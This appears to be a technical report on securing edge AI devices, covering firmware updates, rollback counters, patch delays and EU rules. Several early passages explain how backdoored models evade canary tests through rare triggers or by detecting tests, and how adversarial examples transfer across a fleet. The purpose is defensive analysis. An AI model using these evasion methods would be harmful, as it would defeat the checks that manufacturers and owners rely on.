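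A valid credential also does not prove that the whole device is genuine. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi observe that a device with authentic chips can still be compromised if someone has replaced or modified another part. For example, a camera with a genuine SoC and a substituted image sensor could pass a check of the SoC's identity.

#### Test inputs with known answers

Besides checking a device's identity, a manufacturer can test its behaviour by occasionally sending it inputs with known correct outputs, called canaries. Canaries matter most when an official release contains a backdoor, because that release will pass signature, provenance and attestation checks.

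They are unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor, though. If a trigger appears in a fraction *f* of possible test pictures, *n* random tests include it at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tampered model gives wrong answers on one in a million inputs, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of exposing it. An attacker who chooses an unusual trigger, such as a particular pattern on a jacket, can make that fraction far smaller. A compromised device may also detect the tests and answer them correctly, and an attacker who has extracted the original model can use it to produce the right answers.

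#### Revocation

Revocation cuts a compromised device off from future updates and keys, but it can't disable a device that never reconnects.

To revoke compromised devices, the manufacturer must also be able to identify them. If researchers publish an attack that works on every unit of a product, any unit could be producing forged evidence. The manufacturer can revoke the few units it has identified as compromised and accept the risk from the others, or revoke the whole product line and cut off all the honest owners too.

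#### Different models on different devices

A manufacturer could train several variants of a model with different starting values, data or architectures, so that adversarial examples made from a stolen one are less useful against the rest of the fleet. But adversarial examples often transfer between models trained separately for the same task.

Suppose a fleet has *k* variants in equal numbers, and an example that always fools the stolen variant fools a proportion *t* of the others. The share of the fleet at risk is:

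1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) × *t*

With ten variants and an assumed transfer rate of 60%, the attacker fools 64% of the fleet. Adding variants could not bring this below 60%, so the transfer rate matters more than the number of variants. An attacker who captures several devices can look for examples that fool all the captured variants, and those examples will probably transfer better.

Researchers have trained groups of models to have different weaknesses, but they designed these methods for models that vote together on one device. Oesch and colleagues say it is unknown whether the methods protect a fleet in which each device runs only one model from the group. They propose measuring how well attacks work on devices the attacker has not captured as the number of captured devices rises. The manufacturer also has to train, test and update every model variant, and the verifier needs a separate reference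 value for each.

#### Models locked to their hardware

A hardware-locked model works properly only on a device that holds a secret key, so a copy on another computer gives poor answers. HPNN, from 2020, is one such system. According to Oesch and colleagues, later researchers recovered information about its key without reading the key from the hardware. They used the locked model's architecture and weights, along with queries that returned the model's scores.

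Locking may therefore stop someone who only copies the file, but not someone who can work out the key or recover usable weights in another way. It also doesn't stop an attacker who keeps the device and queries it, either to use the model or to train an imitation.

#### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner prove where a stolen model came from. Some methods embed a message in the weights, while others train the model to give particular wrong answers to a secret set of trigger inputs. With 20 triggers, a ten-category classifier that had never seen them and answered each independently at random would match all the secret answers with a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

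A watermark that is the same in every copy identifies the company that owns the model, but not the device the model leaked from. Tracing the leak requires a different mark, or fingerprint, in each device. But an attacker with two copies can compare them and look for the mark where they differ. The mark also has to survive further training and compression, and must not point to an innocent customer. Even a perfect watermark does not stop a thief from using the model in private, where the owner cannot test it.

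### When shutting a device down is the greater danger

Oesch and colleagues warn that quarantining a healthy drone or interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. A manufacturer could cause this kind of harm by configuring its server to disable any device that fails a check.

Even with a small error rate, shutting down every device that fails the check is likely to disable healthy ones. Suppose a company checks 10,000 heart monitors every day, three of them are compromised, and one healthy monitor in a thousand fails by mistake. On a typical day, about 13 monitors fail, and ten of them are healthy. If each failure led to a shutdown, ten patients a day would lose their monitoring even though their devices were healthy. The company could also make many healthy monitors fail at once by releasing an update before adding the update's hashes to the reference values.

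Attackers can exploit automatic shutdowns too. Someone who can change one measured file on a healthy device can make it fail its next check without defeating any other protection.

A remedy that is safe on one device can be dangerous on another. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. On a camera, this is a useful way to defeat malware that blocks restarts to avoid an update. But a drone that lost its radio link would also stop receiving results, and a restart in mid-air could make it crash.

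The response to a suspected compromise can depend on what the device does. A server can withhold new models and keys from a suspect heart monitor while the monitor continues to sound its local alarm, and a technician can bring a replacement before anyone switches it off. A suspect drone could finish a landing under simple control software that doesn't use the neural network. The manufacturer has to set these rules before the device ships, including what a disconnected device may continue to do and for how long, because it cannot receive instructions while offline.

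## Updating devices in the field

After one compromised camera is revoked, every other camera of that model still has the bug that let the attacker in. To remove the bug, the manufacturer has to replace software on thousands of devices that it can reach only over a network, if at all. The update process has to keep attackers from installing their own software and should never leave a working device unable to start.

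### One update, from build to confirmed start

The IETF's SUIT working group (Software Updates for Internet of Things) has designed a common way to describe an update. Its central piece is a manifest, a small signed file that tells the device what the update contains and how to install it. For a smart camera, a manifest might include these entries:

| Entry | Example | What the camera does with it |
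|---|---|---|
| Vendor and product class | This maker's outdoor camera, second hardware revision | Rejects updates for other hardware |
| Sequence number | 8 | Rejects manifests older than the last one it accepted |
| Required versions | Bootloader 3 or later | Stops if its present software is too old |
| Size and hash of the image | 640 MB and a 256-bit hash | Checks the finished download |
| Storage location | The inactive slot | Knows where to write |

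A slot is an area of flash that holds a complete copy of the system. With two slots, the camera can run from one while it writes to the other:

1. The manufacturer builds and tests the software, computes its hash, writes the manifest and signs it.
2. The camera downloads the manifest and verifies the signature and the sequence number.
3. It compares the product class and required versions with its own. The manifest is tiny, so the camera can reject an unsuitable update before downloading hundreds of megabytes.
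4. It writes the new software to the inactive slot and checks the hash of what it has written.
5. It marks that slot for a trial start and restarts. Secure boot then applies its full acceptance rule to the new software, as it does at every start.
6. The new software runs a health check.
7. If the check passes, the camera commits to the new slot. Otherwise it returns to the old one.

A power cut during the download only delays the update, because the old version is still intact. Switching slots needs more care. If the camera records the switch in a single small write, a power cut leaves either the old slot or the new one selected, and both can start.

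Because software that crashes can't report its own failure, the bootloader lowers a stored count of remaining attempts before each trial start. A watchdog timer restarts the camera if the new software hangs. If the attempts run out without a confirmation, the bootloader goes back to the old slot.

Some chips shorten the check in step 5 when the software hasn't changed. Microchip's *Firmware Image Validation* describes a microcontroller that first tries a fast check when it wakes from deep sleep, comparing an encrypted hash of the firmware with a saved value. The flash controller sets a flag on every write or erase, so the boot code can detect whether an update or an attacker has modified the flash since the last full check.

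### What a health check should test

Starting Linux is a weak test of an update. A camera could also confirm that images arrive from the sensor, that the accelerator's firmware loads, and that the model produces the expected output for a stored test image. Most important, it should confirm that it can still fetch and verify another update, because otherwise it will keep any bugs found later.

Attackers can exploit that last test if it depends on the network. If the camera returns to its old version whenever it fails to reach the manufacturer's server, someone who blocks its connection after each update could keep it on the vulnerable release. Relying only on local tests avoids this, but a version with a broken network driver might pass them. One compromise is to go back only after a long time without contact, and to try the new version again later.

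Health checks also miss faults that affect few devices, such as a crash with one supplier's memory chips. Manufacturers therefore often send an update to a small part of the fleet first. If a fault would disable one camera in 500, releasing the update to 100,000 cameras at once would disable about 200. A first group of 1,000 would lose about two, and the chance of seeing at least one failure there is:

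1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Releasing a security fix slowly gives attackers time to compare the new software with the old, find the bug, and use it on cameras still waiting for the update.

### A counter that only goes up

Two firmware slots make it easy to return to an older version, which helps an attacker if that version has a known bug. The older version still passes the signature check because the manufacturer signed it. Rollback protection rejects a version if the security version number in its signed metadata is lower than the value of a counter that nobody can lower.

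Fuses suit this purpose because a bit can go only from 0 to 1. Ordinary binary counting would not work, since going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) means clearing three bits. A chip can instead count how many bits it has burned. With 16 fuses, a value of 7 looks like this:

1111111000000000

A camera with this value responds to three correctly signed images as follows:

| Image's security version | Test | Result |
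|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 ≥ 7 is false | The camera refuses it |
| 7 | 7 ≥ 7 is true | The camera starts it, and the counter stays at 7 |
| 8 | 8 ≥ 7 is true | The camera tries it, then burns the eighth fuse if the health check passes |

The order in the last row matters. If the camera burned the fuse before the trial and version 8 then crashed, the bootloader would fall back to version 7 in the other slot, but the chip would refuse it because 7 is less than 8, leaving the camera with nothing to run. In that situation, Microchip's microcontroller enters a loop and waits for a restart or a programming tool. Fixing this is more expensive for a camera on a lamp post than for one on a workbench.

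Waiting to burn the fuse also carries a risk, because an attacker can still start version 7 until then. After the fuse burns, version 7 in the spare slot is useless as a backup. The camera can copy version 8 to that slot before burning the fuse, but then a fault that appears only after a month will be in both slots.

#### When the fuses run out

A chip with 32 fuses for its anti-rollback counter can advance the counter 32 times. At one step per monthly release, the fuses would last less than three years. A manufacturer that wants them to last ten years can use about three a year. It can change the marketing version with every release, but it should raise the security version only when a release fixes a flaw serious enough to justify blocking older releases.

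A device with no fuses left can still install updates. But all later releases must share the last anti-rollback version number, so the device can no longer reject the older ones among them.

The counter also needs protection, because an attacker who burned every remaining fuse would make the device refuse all existing software. Microchip's firmware writes the counter, so a flaw in that firmware might let an attacker do this unless the chip restricts the write. It is safer to let only early boot code advance the counter and then lock it until the next restart.

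Many flash chips for phones and embedded computers offer an alternative, a small area called the replay-protected memory block (RPMB). It accepts only writes that carry a valid MAC, and a counter stored there can reach billions. The protection depends on keeping the MAC key inside the trusted execution environment.

#### Old releases that a counter lets through

A camera left in a warehouse may still run version 3 when the current release is version 8. If version 5 has a known bug, an attacker can offer the camera that version, and it will pass the version check because 5 is greater than 3. SUIT treats this as a separate threat from ordinary rollback, and its manifests can include an expiry date. To enforce that date, the camera needs a trustworthy clock, which it may not have when it comes out of storage.

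The counter's lock can also fail. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-52536* (2026), a flaw in AMD's SEV firmware, which protects virtual machines on servers, let software change a lock bit that should have stayed fixed. A privileged attacker could then downgrade the firmware.

Old signed releases can make secure boot easy to bypass if nobody blocks them. PCs rely heavily on lists of forbidden programs, which someone has to update for each program. The security company ESET found outdated shims, small programs that let Linux start under Secure Boot, that still had valid Microsoft signatures. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) reports that 11 such shims, at least one from 2013, made Secure Boot trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years.

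The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) describes malware that used unrevoked boot programs against diplomatic networks in Central Asia, after the attackers had gained administrator access. The computers had current Windows patches but lacked the revocations. An edge device that trusts only its manufacturer's keys would reject Microsoft's shims, but it would still accept its manufacturer's own old releases unless they were revoked.

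### Firmware, driver, runtime and model have to match

An accelerator adds four parts that must work together: its firmware, the kernel driver, the runtime (the library an application uses to load and run a model), and the compiled model. On AMD's NPU, the driver and the firmware exchange messages, so a change to the message format in one can break the other. The compiled model contains instructions that the firmware executes, so a model from a newer compiler may use an instruction that older firmware doesn't support.

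If a fleet could have three versions of each of the four parts in any combination, the manufacturer would have to test 3⁴ = 81 sets. Putting all four parts in one slot, under one manifest, leaves one set to test per release. A camera that returns to its old slot also gets the complete old set back.

This can fail if an update changes something stored outside the slots. Suppose an accelerator module stores its firmware in its own flash. If the camera updates the module and then returns to the old slot, it will have an old driver and new firmware. Accelerators that get their firmware from the host at every start, such as AMD's NPU and Qualcomm's AIC100, avoid this problem because each slot can supply its own copy. Settings can cause similar trouble if the new version converts them to a format that the old one can't read.

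#### How a model update differs

| | Firmware update | Model update |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reason | Fix a bug or a security flaw | Improve accuracy or recognise something new |
| Size | Often a few megabytes | 1.5 GB for the camera's three-billion-parameter model |
| Restart | Usually necessary | Often only the application has to reload |
| Typical sign of failure | A crash, or no start at all | Plausible wrong answers |
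| Returning to the old version | Risky if it has a known flaw | Often safe, and sometimes urgent |

At 10 megabits a second, a 1.5 GB model takes 20 minutes to download, and a manufacturer updating 10,000 cameras has to send 15 terabytes. Sending only the differences between the old and new versions helps less than it does for ordinary software, because retraining can change a large share of the weights, as Abumandour and colleagues found. A new encryption key also changes the whole encrypted file, so the camera would have to apply the differences to the decrypted model inside protected memory. The download can be far smaller if the update replaces only a LoRA adapter.

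A camera can't easily test whether a new model is less accurate than the old one. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, a test on 200 labelled pictures would show about 16 errors instead of 10, which could be chance. A test on 5,000 pictures would show a clear difference, about 400 errors instead of 250, but few cameras have room or time for it, so the manufacturer has to measure accuracy before release. The camera can then run the model on a few stored pictures and compare its outputs with the manufacturer's, which would reveal a damaged file or a mismatched runtime.

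It is useful to be able to return quickly to an earlier model, so it makes sense to give models their own pair of slots and a separate counter in rewritable protected storage. Burning a fuse for every model would waste fuses and could force a fleet to keep a bad model. Each model's manifest still has to state which firmware and runtime versions the model needs.

### The HummingBoard that stopped starting

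*Hailo Hummingboard bricked after SWUpdate*, a post on the forum of the board maker SolidRun, describes an update that reported success but left the device unusable. The device was a SolidRun HummingBoard with a Hailo-15, from the same family of camera chips as the Hailo-15H. Its user had built a custom Linux system from the published source code and installed it with SWUpdate, an open-source update tool.

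All three phases of the installation finished without an error. After the restart, the chip's control processor rejected the certificate in flash because it was a development certificate, and the board restarted in an endless loop. The main processor never started, so the bootloader never ran, and one of the board's recovery modes failed for the same reason.

According to the user, the update package had overwritten the board's original production certificate with a development certificate that the build tools had created. The board's production firmware accepts only production certificates. Keeping the old certificate would not have been enough, because the build tools had also signed the new Linux image with a development key, and the next check would have rejected that image.

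The official recovery tool then would not run. Two releases of it reported that their version did not match the recovery firmware they had just loaded. The user wrote a replacement that skipped this version check, restored seven boot files from SolidRun's prebuilt release and then reinstalled the rest of the system.

SolidRun replied that the certificate was a dummy and that customers who want secure builds should ask for a valid one, which Hailo generates. It also acknowledged that Hailo's tools and firmware can be incompatible across versions, and advised using the tool version that matches each build.

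Secure boot worked as intended here and rejected software without a production signature. The fault was in the updater, which overwrote the only working certificate without checking whether the chip would accept the new one. It could have checked the certificate's type against the chip's state and stopped before the overwrite. A second slot for Linux would not have helped, because the certificate was needed before either slot could start. Boot files that every slot depends on need their own backup, or an update process that tests them before replacing the last good copy.

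This is one user's report about a development board, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen in finished products. But the same mix-up could happen in a factory, and a manufacturer that sent such a package to a whole fleet would have to recover every device by hand.

### How long a Jetson fix took

ONEKEY published a timeline for the flaw in the Jetson's start-up script, which let someone with physical access obtain the disk key. Kaiser gives these dates, all in 2026:

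| Date | Days since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 0 | ONEKEY reports the flaw to NVIDIA |
| 17 June | 28 | NVIDIA confirms that it can reproduce the flaw |
| 13 August | 85 | NVIDIA says it has a fix, wants to warn its partners first and asks for more time |
| 1 September | 104 | The extended deadline |
| 3 September | 106 | ONEKEY publishes, with one branch still unfixed |

ONEKEY normally publishes vulnerabilities 90 days after reporting them. It allowed 14 more days because NVIDIA said a fix was near, but NVIDIA declined to show ONEKEY the advisory for partners. Owners of devices on the unfixed software branch had only workarounds.

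The flaw also had no public CVE number yet. Many companies find vulnerable devices by checking their software against a list of these numbers, and such a search would have missed it.

After NVIDIA releases a fix, most owners still have to wait for the company that made their robot or camera to merge it into its own system, test it with its own model, sign it and distribute it. Warning partners early gives them a head start, but only 21 days passed between NVIDIA's message and ONEKEY's publication.

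Device makers have to repeat this work regularly. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson* lists four NVIDIA security bulletins for Jetson products in 2025, two in February and one each in July and October. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) reports that another bulletin, on 24 November 2026, disclosed ten flaws in Jetson and IGX Thor products, one rated critical and eight rated high. The critical flaw was a memory error in NVIDIA's video software that could let an attacker run code.

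### An 18-year-old flaw in shared boot code

EDK II is the open-source code from which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware. CVE-2026-97631 is a flaw in its code for network boot, which lets a machine load its operating system from a server instead of its own disk. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that an attacker who can reach the machine while it boots this way can overflow a fixed-size buffer with oversized error messages. This reliably crashes the machine. An attacker who also knows the exact firmware build can run code before the operating system loads.

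Google's firmware team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system based on Google's Gemini models, then started an unsigned operating system on a test machine with Secure Boot still enabled. In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model independently found the same flaw from the source code alone. It also wrote a fix, tests and detection rules, which Anthropic's researchers verified. Both companies trace the faulty calculation to April 2008.

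The source code was fixed on 15 October. A week later TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, published an advisory rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10. The affected package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February TianoCore had ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained package. Nine other flaws that Quarkslab found in the same network code had become public in January 2024.

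#### From source fix to device

A fix in EDK II protects a machine only once it is in that machine's firmware. ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026) lists AMI, Insyde and Phoenix among the firmware suppliers that use EDK II. Each supplier has to adapt the fix, each board maker has to build and sign new firmware for each model, and each owner has to install it.

ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) summarized the status of these fixes at the start of December. Microsoft had fixed its own EDK II variant on 26 October. HPE had new firmware builds for several server families, dated 11 to 13 November, about four weeks after the source fix. Supermicro was releasing firmware model by model and offered it for many older boards only on request. AMD referred customers to their hardware makers.

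Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that deployed machines could wait months for a fix. According to ThreatRoundup, the company estimates that critical UEFI fixes take 6 to 12 months or more, which would put this one between April and October 2027 or later. Nobody had reported an attack by early December, but exploit code was reportedly available in three public repositories.

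Secrecy can't protect devices through such a long wait if other people's AI systems can find the same bug. Google and Anthropic found the same one within about four months of each other. According to ThreatRoundup, EDK II's maintainers now argue that keeping such findings secret gains little. Publishing early lets owners turn off network boot while they wait, but it also alerts attackers before most machines have the fix. For devices that take a year to update, no disclosure date avoids both alerting attackers early and leaving owners unwarned for months.

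#### Which edge boards it affects

No one seems to have published a list of affected edge boards, so owners have to work out their exposure from how a device starts. Industrial PCs with UEFI firmware from one of the large suppliers probably contain the flawed code. Jetson modules probably do too, because NVIDIA builds their UEFI stage from EDK II and supports network boot. The HummingBoard shouldn't have this flaw, because it starts Linux with U-Boot, a separate program.

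A device can contain the flawed code without being exposed to attack. According to ThreatRoundup, Red Hat says this flaw does not expose systems that boot from a local disk or are already running. Most edge devices boot from their own flash, so their main exposure is probably in a factory or repair shop that installs software over a network, where one attacker could reach many devices in turn. Someone with physical access to a finished device might also select network boot in its set-up menu, if the manufacturer left the menu unlocked. Mass production makes attacks easier because thousands of devices share one firmware build.

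A manufacturer can also leave out the code. *Bare-Metal Secure Boot on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfBoot* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a small bootloader from the company wolfSSL that replaces the Orin's whole UEFI stage. Less code means fewer bugs of this kind, but the manufacturer depends on wolfSSL for fixes and has to move existing devices to a new start-up sequence.

### What is known about patch delays

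Anthropic's range is an estimate for computers with UEFI, and the Jetson timeline ends when NVIDIA released its fix. Neither shows how long it takes for a camera or robot in service to be patched. There seem to be no published measurements for edge AI devices, partly because manufacturers hold the records of which updates each device has installed.

The reasons for delay are better documented. In a podcast by the firmware security company Eclypsium, the hosts describe owners who have to install a broad upgrade to fix a few flaws. The upgrade may change settings or break compatibility, so the owners retest everything before installing it. One host argued that AI may speed up finding bugs more than fixing them, which is consistent with the EDK II case.

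Some devices never get a fix. Binarly (2024) reported a flaw in the web server inside an Intel server product. Intel replied that the product had reached end of life and would get no more updates, so the nearly six-year-old bug will remain for as long as anyone uses the machine. *Firmwhere?* (Cashdollar, 2025) describes a similar case in cameras, the rediscovery of a vulnerability in old Vivotek firmware.

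### When no patch is possible

An owner may be unable to patch a device because the flaw is in its boot ROM, the manufacturer has closed or ended support, or the device can't be taken out of service. The owner can then try to make the flaw harder for attackers to reach or the device less valuable to them.

A locked cabinet, a higher mounting point or a sealed port will stop a passer-by from getting physical access to the device, but won't stop its owner. A tamper seal may reveal tampering by a more patient attacker.

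If an attacker can take over a chip during start-up, the owner should assume that any key the chip's software can read is compromised. Keys that open other systems can move to a server that releases them briefly, or to a secure element that never reveals them. A compromised main processor could still make the secure element use a key, so the element or the server should limit how often and for what purpose each key is used. The owner needs to replace keys shared across a fleet on every device, including devices that no one has attacked.

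**Operators and manufacturers can limit what the device may do.** An operator can put a camera on a network where it can reach only its recording server, with credentials that only let it upload its own video. The manufacturer can stop sending it valuable new models and let it run an older or public one. On a robot, a separate controller can cap speed and force regardless of what the compromised computer requests.

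Replacing the hardware is the only remedy that removes a flaw in silicon. A retired device still contains its keys and model weights, so the owner should erase what can be erased, revoke the device's credentials and destroy any chip whose fuses hold a shared secret before the device reaches a second-hand market.

### Legal duties to patch

Until recently, a manufacturer's duty to patch depended mostly on contracts and general product law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets direct requirements for most products with software that can connect to a device or network. It exempts cars and medical devices that fall under their own EU rules.

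Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The duty also covers products already on the market.

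A flaw must be exploited, not just serious, to trigger the reporting deadline. ONEKEY demonstrated its Jetson attack during an audit, and nobody has reported attacks using CVE-2026-97631, so on that evidence neither would require a report. An exploited driver flaw, like those attackers used against Qualcomm phones, would require one.

The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, to products placed on the market from then on and to older ones that are substantially modified. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless they expect the product to be in use for less time. The period must reflect how long people will use the product, so five years may be too short for an industrial robot. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer.

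Manufacturers must generally provide security updates free of charge and without delay. Where technically feasible, they must also provide them separately from new features, which addresses the owners' complaint about broad upgrades. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainer and share any fix it has made. For EDK II's network code, the maintainer would have been hard to identify.

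Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions poisoned training data, manipulated models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary camera that counts shoppers may not be high-risk, in which case the Cyber Resilience Act matters more.

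UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of software updates and to follow a documented process for managing them. Before an update begins, the car must have enough power to finish it or recover from it. If an update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. A car computer with two slots can meet the recovery requirement by restoring the old version, as long as it has not already advanced its rollback counter.
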